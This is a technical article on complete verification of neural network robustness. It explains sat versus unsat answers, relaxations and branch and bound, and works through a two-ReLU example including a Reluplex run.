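# Complete verification of neural network robustness: sat and unsat instances and their role in comparing verifiers

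## Robustness questions and the answers a verifier can give

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Much of the work concerns the local robustness of image classifiers. A classifier is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change the class it assigns. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Given enough time and memory, a complete verifier always returns either "sat", meaning that some small change alters the class, or "unsat", meaning that none does.

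A single example is enough to establish a sat answer, but an unsat answer requires an argument that covers infinitely many inputs. Verifiers usually reach the two answers by different methods, so a tool can be quick at one and slow at the other. The result of comparing tools therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the comparison includes.

### Scores, small changes and the margin

A classifier turns an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel brightnesses) into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k, and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

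margin(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)

If a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 7.2 for "3", 5.9 for "8" and lower scores for every other digit, the margin is 7.2 − 5.9 = 1.3. A positive margin means the network classifies the input correctly.

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network classifies correctly at first but misclassifies after a slight change. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the change can be too small for a person to notice, and that accidental disturbances can have the same effect as malicious ones. The paper's example of where this matters is a car that reads traffic signs.

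A "small" change to an input x₀ is usually defined as one that stays within the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others, and the ball is shaped like a box. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), instead defines robustness with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates.

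Even when ε looks small, the box contains too many images to test one by one. A 28-by-28-pixel digit has 784 coordinates, so its box has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, a radius of 0.1 leaves each pixel at least 26 permitted values, which makes more than 10^1,100 different images.

The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if the correct class beats every other class everywhere in the box:

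min_{‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε} ( f_y(x) − f_k(x) ) > 0 for every class k ≠ y

This is equivalent to the margin staying positive throughout. With ten classes there are nine minima, and all of them must be positive.

The definition concerns one input at a time. A proof for one picture of a 3 does not cover another picture of a 3 unless that picture lies in the same box. If the network misclassifies x₀, then x₀ is itself a counterexample and the question is trivial, so benchmark designers usually leave such images out. Robustness is also monotone in the radius, so a counterexample at ε = 0.1 is still one at ε = 0.2, and a proof at 0.2 covers 0.1. Each correctly classified image therefore has a threshold radius (possibly infinite) below which the answer is unsat and above which it is sat. By choosing the radii, benchmark designers also determine, knowingly or not, the mix of sat and unsat instances.

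The use of ">" in the robustness condition determines how ties are treated. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use "≥" instead, so an input on which two classes tie still counts as robust. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, breaks ties in favour of the class with the smallest index. If the smallest margin in the box is exactly zero, the same network and image can be sat under one convention and unsat under another, even when every tool is correct. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but they affect what a verifier can guarantee.

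### Why sat is the bad news

Verifiers do not work on the robustness statement directly. They work on its negation, and search for a violation:

Is there an x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and f_k(x) ≥ f_y(x) for at least one k ≠ y?

An x of this kind is called a counterexample, or witness. The verifier searches for values that meet a list of constraints: the input lies in the box, each neuron's output follows from the network's weights, and some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Logicians call a list of constraints satisfiable, hence "sat", if some choice of values meets all of them. The constraints here describe a failure, so sat means the failure can happen and unsat means it can't. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines a verification query as always asking whether something exists.

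The same question can be posed as an optimisation problem. Bunel and colleagues add a final layer to the network so that a single output measures how well the property holds, then check the sign of that output's minimum over the box. The property holds if the minimum is positive, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A verifier does not need the exact minimum, because it can settle the question by proving that the minimum is above zero or by finding any input in the box whose output is below zero.

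An instance consists of one image, one network, one radius and one time limit, and people measure a verifier's success by the number of instances it solves. VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, uses the term this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest edition. Some verifiers split a ten-class instance into nine queries, one for each wrong class. The instance is sat if any query is sat, and unsat only if all nine are unsat.

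Tools and papers use a variety of words for the two answers.

| Sat | Unsat |
|---|---|
| a counterexample exists | no counterexample exists |
| not robust | robust |
| property violated | property holds |
| falsified, disproved | verified, proved |
| unsafe | safe |

The words "verified" and "specification" can mislead. "Verified" sometimes means unsat and sometimes means solved, whether the answer is sat or unsat. *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's paper on the verifier of that name, uses both senses. For one benchmark, its results table lists 139 unsat answers under "Verify" and 47 sat answers under "Falsify", but the accompanying text combines them in the claim that the tool could "verify all 186 problems". In VNN-COMP, a specification file describes a counterexample, so a network that satisfies the specification violates the property.

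### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete ones

An attack only searches for counterexamples. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moving back into the box whenever a step leaves it. It often finds a counterexample within seconds. When it doesn't, one may still exist, because PGD may have settled in a local minimum of the margin that is not the lowest point in the box. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". An attack can therefore answer sat or fail to answer, but it can never answer unsat.

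An incomplete verifier replaces the network's exact constraints with a relaxation, a looser set that is easier to solve. The relaxation allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. If the margin stays positive under the relaxation, it is also positive in the real network, and the verifier can answer unsat.

Loose bounds can prevent a verifier from reaching a decision. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only each neuron's range, and not the relation between them, has to allow for any difference between −1 and 1. König and colleagues note that such errors build up, since the bounds for each layer depend on those for the layer before. So a network whose true smallest margin is 0.4 may get a computed lower bound of −0.3, and so may a network that is not robust. Since both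 cases can give the same bound, the tool has to return "unknown".

A method returns "unknown" when it cannot decide the question, and "timeout" when it reaches the time limit before finishing, though it might have finished with more time. In the table below, each attack runs its candidate through the network before reporting it, and the incomplete verifier has no built-in attack.

| Tool | If a counterexample exists | If none exists |
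|---|---|---|
| Attack | sat, or no answer | no answer, ever |
| Sound incomplete verifier | unknown, always | unsat or unknown |
| Complete verifier, unlimited time | sat | unsat |
| Complete verifier, time limit | sat or timeout | unsat or timeout |
| Faulty verifier | possibly a false unsat | possibly a false sat |

Only the last row contains outright errors. In every other row, the worst outcome is that the tool gives no answer, and errors arise when people take a failed attack as evidence that the network is robust, or a failed proof as evidence that it is not.

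A verifier is sound if it answers unsat only when no counterexample exists. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time and memory, settles every instance of the class it supports. König and colleagues use the terms in roughly this way. Isac and colleagues instead call a verifier sound if it never gives a wrong answer of either kind, and complete if it always terminates. By their definitions, a program that prints "unsat" for every network is complete but not sound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound.

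In practice a complete verifier contains both of the other tools. Bunel and colleagues show that several early verifiers are versions of one scheme, branch and bound. For each part of the problem, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation and an upper bound from concrete inputs. It discards the part if the lower bound is positive, and returns sat if a concrete input has a negative margin. Otherwise it splits the part into smaller ones, where the relaxation is tighter, and repeats the process. Duong and colleagues write that NeuralSAT, like most high-performing verifiers, also runs attacks to find counterexamples quickly. The speed of sat answers therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attack, which doesn't help on unsat instances because they have no counterexamples.

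### The evidence behind each answer

A sat answer comes with a counterexample, which is only a list of numbers. Anyone can check that each number lies within ε of the original, run the network on the list and see which class wins. The check takes a moment and requires no trust in the verifier, or even any knowledge of how it works. (Rounding can blur the result when the two top scores nearly tie.)

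An unsat answer means that no point in the box is a counterexample. It can't be checked by running the network on a single input, so its correctness depends on the verifier's reasoning and code. If a bug makes one bound slightly too optimistic, the verifier may discard a region that contains a counterexample and print "unsat" with no sign of an error. A failed attack adds only a little confidence, since attacks can also fail on networks that are not robust. Some verifiers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, which takes extra time and storage.

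The VNN-COMP rules take account of this difference. The organisers generally do not know the correct answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that claims a violation, and its answer counts as correct if and only if it produces a valid counterexample. This is sensible because only a sat answer can easily be backed by evidence. However, a tool loses points for a false unsat only if a competitor finds the counterexample it missed. A false unsat is therefore most likely to go unnoticed on the hardest sat instances, where every attack fails.

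The same asymmetry appears in complexity theory. For networks built from ReLUs, neurons that output max(0, z), deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide. They also rely on the classical fact that if a ReLU network has a counterexample, it has one that can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Every sat instance therefore has short evidence. The opposite question, whether the network is robust, belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. Unless NP and co-NP coincide, which most complexity theorists doubt, some unsat instances have no short proof in any proof system. This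 is a worst-case result, and many practical instances have proofs of manageable size.

### Where completeness ends

A complete verifier can exist for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input through, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is linear on the part of the box where those states occur, and linear programming can determine exactly whether that part contains a counterexample. The number of combinations of states is finite, so checking them all eventually produces an answer. Bollig's notes give another route to the same conclusion, by translating ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic with a decision procedure.

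A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer eventually, but not necessarily within the time limit. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out nearly all of them in bulk, but they can still run out of time. On a given benchmark, a complete verifier may therefore leave many instances unsolved, and an incomplete one may solve more.

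The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the rounded one. Modeling the rounding exactly can change the problem's complexity. Wurm cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showing that, if the specification may refer to individual bits, verifying networks with finite-width numbers is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

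Smooth activation functions pose a more basic problem. The sigmoid, σ(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), and tanh are curved everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly, and the argument from combinations of states no longer applies. Asking whether any algorithm could settle every instance for such networks leads to an old question in logic. In 1951 Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) recounts that he asked in the same work whether this remains true after adding the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is correct. Nobody has settled the question without such an assumption, and in November 2026 Bournez and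 colleagues still described exact verification for smooth activations as depending on contested hypotheses.

Isac and colleagues connected the two problems. One direction is simple. Wherever a network computes s = σ(t), replace that step with the equation (exp(t) + 1) · s = exp(t). The verification query becomes a statement about real numbers with exponentiation, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also be a complete verifier. The other direction has to recover multiplication and exponentiation from neurons, although a network only ever multiplies its variables by fixed weights. Their construction uses a third activation function, NLReLU, which is τ(z) = ln(max(0, z) + 1), and the identity

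σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x) = ln(x) for 0 < x < 1

Logarithms turn products into sums, so networks with ln can express the product of two variables, and from that a restricted form of the exponential. This restricted form is known to be enough, so a complete verifier for networks with all these activations would answer Tarski's question.

The proof does not establish the result for sigmoid and tanh alone, though it is sometimes stated that way. Isac and colleagues say that the second direction currently needs NLReLU, a rare activation. For ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks, they show only that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would yield a complete verifier. Their argument does not show that a negative answer would rule one out. For a simpler case, *Verisig* (2018), a paper on systems with neural network controllers, proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a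 single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

A verifier can check a sigmoid network by repeatedly splitting the input box into smaller pieces and computing careful bounds on each. If the smallest margin over the box is positive, the bounds eventually become tight enough to prove it. If it is negative, the procedure eventually finds an input that shows this. The only problem case is a smallest margin of exactly zero, where the lower bounds rise towards zero, the margins of the best inputs found fall towards it, and the procedure never stops. For a ReLU network, linear programming with exact fractions can determine that the smallest margin is exactly zero.

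Allowing a tolerance removes the problem. Bournez and colleagues study a version in which the verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the region of wrong decisions and no if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. Tools such as NeuralSAT already accept sigmoid and tanh networks, and the lack of a termination guarantee does not affect the correctness of the sat and unsat answers they return. They are far more likely to give no answer because they reach the time limit than because the margin is exactly zero.

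## A two-neuron classifier proved robust at one radius and broken at another

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand, and a verifier takes the same steps on a large one. The network below assigns a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, to class A or class B:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

f_A = 1.4 and f_B = h₁ + h₂

Class A's score is constant. At the origin, (0, 0), both ReLUs output 0, so class A wins by 1.4. At (1, 0), both output 1, so f_B is 2 and class B wins. The correct class at the origin is A, and the question is whether any point within distance ε of the origin is classified differently.

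### The question as a list of constraints

For ε = 0.5, a counterexample is a set of values that meets all of these constraints at once:

- −0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 (the input lies in the box)
- the six equations above (the values come from this network)
- f_B ≥ f_A (class B wins or ties)

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) write every query about a ReLU network as a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and". Only the two maximums, which come from the ReLUs, make the list here difficult to solve. Without them it would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables.

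Verifiers read their queries from files, usually in a format called VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe it as a combination of two existing formats. One file holds the network in ONNX, a common format for trained models, and another holds the property in the notation of SMT-LIB, a language for general-purpose logic solvers. In version 1.0, the property file for the example looks like this:

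```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs x₁ and x₂, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the outputs f_A and f_B. The comparison sign comes first, so (<= X_0 0.5) means x₁ ≤ 0.5. The file is a conjunction, so every assertion must hold. It omits the network's equations because the verifier reads them from the ONNX file. The ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ don't appear either, because VNN-LIB 1.0 allows a query variables only for the network's inputs and outputs (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024, *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*).

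People rarely type such files by hand. The CAISAR platform generates them from a more readable language, and its test files on the Frama-C server contain lines in this style. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit and ten classes, the format needs 794 declarations and 1,568 bounds before any conditions on the scores. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

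Demarchi and colleagues also object that users have to negate the property themselves, which is easy to get wrong. In their example, a cruise control's suggested acceleration, y₀, should stay between −3 and 1. VNN-COMP verifiers treat the assertions as the description of a counterexample, so the correct assertion has to describe the unsafe accelerations: (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)). If someone asserted the two safe bounds instead, a verifier would return sat as soon as it found an input with a safe acceleration.

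Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or semantics, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that different solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the successor in December 2025. It defines a query as satisfiable exactly when some input makes all the assertions true. After a line giving the version number, the example becomes:

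```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.5))

(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The word "real" means the verifier may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. A user who wants to account for the rounding names a machine type such as float32 instead. The new version also allows queries about several networks or about hidden layers, so a user could bound h₁ directly. It shortens the declarations for a digit from 794 lines to a few, but every pixel still needs two bounds.

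Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version. Tools could read most of the 2.0 versions and used the 1.0 files when they encountered a construct they didn't support.

### A third class turns the last line into an "or"

Suppose the network has a third class, C, with score Y_2. Robustness now requires both f_A > f_B and f_A > f_C everywhere in the box. It fails if either inequality fails, so the last assertion in the 1.0 file becomes:

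```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Ten classes would give nine alternatives inside the "or".

Writing two separate assertions instead would describe an input at which B and C both score at least as high as A. If class C always scored 0, no such input would exist at any radius, and a correct verifier would answer unsat even where B scores far above A. The user would then wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

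Verifiers either split the "or" into separate queries, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes, or use Bunel and colleagues' extra output layer. Here, that layer computes the smaller of f_A − f_B and f_A − f_C.

### Two bounds that fall short at ε = 0.5

Back in the two-class network, the margin is 1.4 − h₁ − h₂, and a proof of robustness has to show that it stays above zero. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

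1. With both inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, z₁ and z₂ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. A ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum f_B is therefore at most 2.
4. The margin is at least 1.4 − 2 = −0.6.

The bound is negative, so it neither proves nor disproves robustness. h₁ reaches 1 only at the input (0.5, 0.5), and h₂ reaches 1 only at (0.5, −0.5). No single input does both, but interval arithmetic allows for it because it doesn't track how the two neurons depend on x₂.

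A better bound comes from the relaxation that Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Ehlers replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph of the ReLU. The third is a straight line across the top, and the relaxation allows the points between that line and the graph, though the network cannot produce them.

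Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the third inequality is h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the two neurons gives:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. The margin is therefore at least 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, which is much closer to proving robustness but still doesn't prove it. A linear programming solver can't improve this bound with the same inequalities because at the input (0.5, 0), for instance, they allow h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, although both are really 0.5.

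In other networks, the triangle relaxation is enough. The running example in Bunel and colleagues' paper has two ReLUs, inputs between −2 and 2, and an output that should stay above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, and the triangle relaxation gives −4, which proves the property without any splitting. (The paper prints the improved bound as −3, which must be a slip, because the input (2, 2) produces −4.)

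The same calculations work for any radius ε, with z₁ and z₂ ranging from −2ε to 2ε. The last row of the table gives the true minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.5 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.4 − 4ε | −0.6 | ε < 0.35 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.4 − 3ε | −0.1 | ε < 0.467 |
| Exact minimum | 1.4 − 2ε | 0.4 | ε < 0.7 |

f_B is always the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2ε in the box, and the input (ε, 0) reaches that value, which gives the exact minimum. For radii between 0.467 and 0.7, the network is robust, but neither bound is enough to prove it.

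### Splitting on the ReLUs

After reaching a lower bound of −0.1, a complete verifier splits the box into a part where h₁ is inactive and a part where it is active, and bounds the margin in each. In each part, h₁ is a linear function of the inputs, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

If h₁ is inactive, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0. The other neuron is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. This part of the box therefore contains no counterexample, and the verifier can stop searching it.

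If h₁ is active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The verifier still has to relax h₂, whose input can take any value from −1 to 1 as before. This gives:

f_B ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The bound on the margin is again −0.1. The worst point is now (0.5, 0.5), where the relaxation allows h₂ = 0.5 although its real value is 0. Splitting this part on h₂ gives two cases. When h₂ is inactive, f_B = x₁ + x₂, and when it is active, f_B = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Both are at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.4 in each case.

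| Case | f_B, or its upper bound | Margin at least | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | x₁ + 1 | −0.1 | split on h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | 1 | 0.4 | close |
| h₁ active | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 | −0.1 | split on h₂ |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 | close |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ | 0.4 | close |

The three closed cases cover the whole box, so the answer is unsat and the network is robust at ε = 0.5. Reluplex, the solver known for its use on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, makes splits like these inside a version of the simplex method. MIPVerify, which researchers used to compute the exact adversarial accuracy of image classifiers, gives each ReLU a 0-1 variable and leaves the splitting to an integer-programming solver.

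Bunel and colleagues also consider cutting the input box itself, which gives a shorter proof of the same answer here. Cutting the box at x₁ = 0 leaves only two cases to check. In the left half, z₁ and z₂ are at most 0.5, so f_B is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.4. In the right half, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 1, and the triangle relaxation gives f_B ≤ (2x₁ + 1)/1.5 ≤ 1.34, so the margin is at least 0.06.

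Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs, but Bunel and colleagues found it inadequate for large networks, where the ReLUs offer many more places to split. According to Duong and colleagues, NeuralSAT splits input ranges when there are few inputs and splits on neurons when there are many.

Ehlers's method can avoid splitting here by adding the counterexample condition, f_B ≥ 1.4, to the relaxed constraints before tightening the bounds. Since f_B ≤ x₁ + 1, any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.4. In that strip, z₁ and z₂ can't fall below −0.1, so the triangles become much thinner, and the new upper bound on f_B is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. That contradicts f_B ≥ 1.4, so there is no counterexample. However, tightening requires extra linear programs for every neuron, and in a large network they can take more computation than the splits they avoid.

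### One point is enough at ε = 0.8

At ε = 0.8 the box includes the input (0.8, 0), where z₁ = z₂ = 0.8. So f_B = 1.6 and the margin is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2. The network classifies this input as B, so the answer is sat.

A verifier can find such a point before splitting. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, which is inconclusive by itself. But the linear programming solver also returns an input that minimizes the relaxed margin, and here that input always has x₁ = 0.8. The network's real margin there is −0.2, whatever x₂ is. At ε = 0.5, the same check yields an input with x₁ = 0.5 and a real margin of 0.4, so the verifier has to continue.

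PGD usually finds a counterexample here too, but success depends on the starting point. Where x₁ < −|x₂|, both ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. That region makes up a quarter of the box, which is one reason to run an attack from several random starting points.

Counterexamples also become scarcer as the radius shrinks toward the threshold of 0.7. They fill about 6.6% of the box at ε = 0.8 and about 0.7% at ε = 0.71, so random guessing would need an average of about 15 tries to find one at ε = 0.8 and about 140 at ε = 0.71. In a network with hundreds of inputs, counterexamples can fill a far smaller share of the box, so random guessing usually fails.

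### The tie at ε = 0.7

At exactly ε = 0.7, the smallest margin is zero. The input (0.7, 0) gives f_B = f_A = 1.4, and no input in the box makes f_B exceed f_A. The query is therefore sat if its condition is f_B ≥ f_A and unsat if it is f_B > f_A, a difference of one equals sign in the VNN-LIB file.

Bunel and colleagues' 2017 definition counts ties as robust, so the network is robust at 0.7. They changed the sign to ">" in their extended 2019 paper, which makes the network not robust at 0.7.

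Rounding can have the same effect. Computers usually store decimals such as 0.7 as binary approximations. In one CAISAR test file, a radius of 0.01 appears as 0.010000000000000000208... The double-precision number nearest to 0.7 is slightly less than 0.7. If a verifier rounds the radius this way but keeps the score of 1.4 exact, the smallest margin becomes positive, by about 10⁻¹⁶, and the answer changes from sat to unsat. If it rounds both numbers, the tie returns, because the stored value of 1.4 is exactly twice the stored value of 0.7.

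### Why the procedure always ends, and why it can be slow

With n ReLUs, each branch ends after at most n splits, and each of the at most 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states leaves only a linear program to solve. Two ReLUs give at most four combinations, or seven cases counting the whole box and the intermediate splits, and the proof at ε = 0.5 needed five of those seven.

This argument requires a bounding method that is exact once every ReLU is fixed, which interval arithmetic is not. When h₁ and h₂ are both active, it still puts each of them between 0 and 1 and returns −0.6, because it does not account for their sum being 2x₁. The branch-and-bound pseudocode in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns "false", meaning sat, if the bound is negative and no ReLU is left to split. This rule is correct if the bound at that stage comes from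 linear programming, but with interval arithmetic it would declare the example broken at ε = 0.5, where it is robust.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional ReLU. A verifier that checked every combination, solving a thousand linear programs a second, would need about 12 days for 30 ReLUs and 35 years for 40. Real verifiers avoid most of this work. They don't need to split a ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the box. Around (−1, 0) with a radius of 0.4, for example, both neurons of the classifier are always inactive, and interval arithmetic alone proves a margin of 1.4. Closing a case early also removes every combination below it, so closing "h₁ inactive" removed two of the four.

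Many combinations can't occur. With two inputs and one layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Forty lines divide a plane into at most 821 regions, so at most 821 of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations are possible. This limit is weaker for images because they have so many inputs. If a layer has no more ReLUs than the image has pixels, every combination may be possible.

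Ren and colleagues recorded the trees of cases that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, built for five image classifiers. The trees they list have between 163 and 2,535 cases, while a full tree for only 11 ReLUs would have 4,095. They also found that the bound usually rises or stays level from one split to the next, as it did in the example (−0.1, −0.1, 0.4). In four of the five networks, more than 97% of the paths had no drop in the bound; in the fifth, the figure was 72%.

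The middle step in the example required a bound calculation that proved inconclusive. Ren and colleagues' method tries to skip such steps by splitting on several ReLUs at once. It cut the average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 instances.

### When the search can stop

The verifier can answer sat as soon as it finds a counterexample in any case, because that is also a counterexample for the whole box. To answer unsat, it must prove that no case contains one.

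The order in which a verifier visits the cases therefore matters mainly for sat instances. At ε = 0.8, three of the four combinations of ReLU states contain counterexamples, and the fourth, with both ReLUs inactive, has a margin of 1.4 everywhere. A verifier that starts with the fourth has to continue to another case, while one that starts with any of the others can finish there. A sat instance can take as long as an unsat one if its only counterexamples lie in the last case visited.

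Reordering the cases doesn't help with an unsat instance, because the verifier has to close every case in the tree. To finish sooner, it needs a smaller tree, which takes tighter bounds or a better choice of ReLUs to split on. If it has closed 2,000 cases when time runs out and one remains, it has to report a timeout, because that case could still contain a counterexample.

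## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The words "sat" and "unsat" came to neural network verification from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may include statements from a "theory", such as arithmetic on real numbers. One part of the solver handles "and", "or" and "not", and another part, the theory solver, checks whether the arithmetic statements can all be true at once.

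Researchers had tried SMT solvers on neural networks by 2010, but only on networks with up to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a theory solver that handles ReLUs directly and applied it to networks with 300 of them. The solver's name is short for "ReLU with Simplex". The paper also proves that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

### Repair first, split later

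A general-purpose SMT solver can express a ReLU with input z and output h as an "or": either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. With n ReLUs, it may have to work through 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. Reluplex delays choosing between the two cases by treating z and h as separate variables that can temporarily violate h = max(0, z).

The rest of the method is simplex, the standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. At each step, simplex moves one such variable back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. Reluplex adds a second kind of step, which changes z or h so that the pair satisfies the ReLU constraint.

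The two-neuron classifier from the previous section shows how this works at ε = 0.8. The equations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and f_B = h₁ + h₂. The inputs must stay between −0.8 and 0.8, h₁ and h₂ can't be negative, and a counterexample needs f_B ≥ 1.4. One possible run is:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | f_B | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f_B is below 1.4 |
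| Raise f_B by raising h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | h₁ doesn't match z₁ |
| Raise z₁ by raising x₁ | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | x₁ is above 0.8, h₂ doesn't match z₂ |
| Lower x₁ and raise x₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | h₂ doesn't match z₂ |
| Raise h₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | nothing |

The input (0.8, 0.6) is a counterexample, and the run reached it without splitting on either ReLU.

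Repairs can also undo each other. In the last step, the solver could have kept f_B at 1.4 and lowered h₁ to 1.2 to make room for h₂. The values in the first pair would then differ again, and repairing them would make the values in the second pair differ. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair. When the count reaches five, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive.

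Reluplex returns sat as soon as every variable is in range and every pair satisfies its ReLU constraint. A case has no solution when some variable is out of range and no other variable can be changed within its own range to bring it back. For example, at ε = 0.5 with both ReLUs active, f_B needs to reach 1.4 but can't rise above 1. Reluplex returns unsat once it has ruled out every case.

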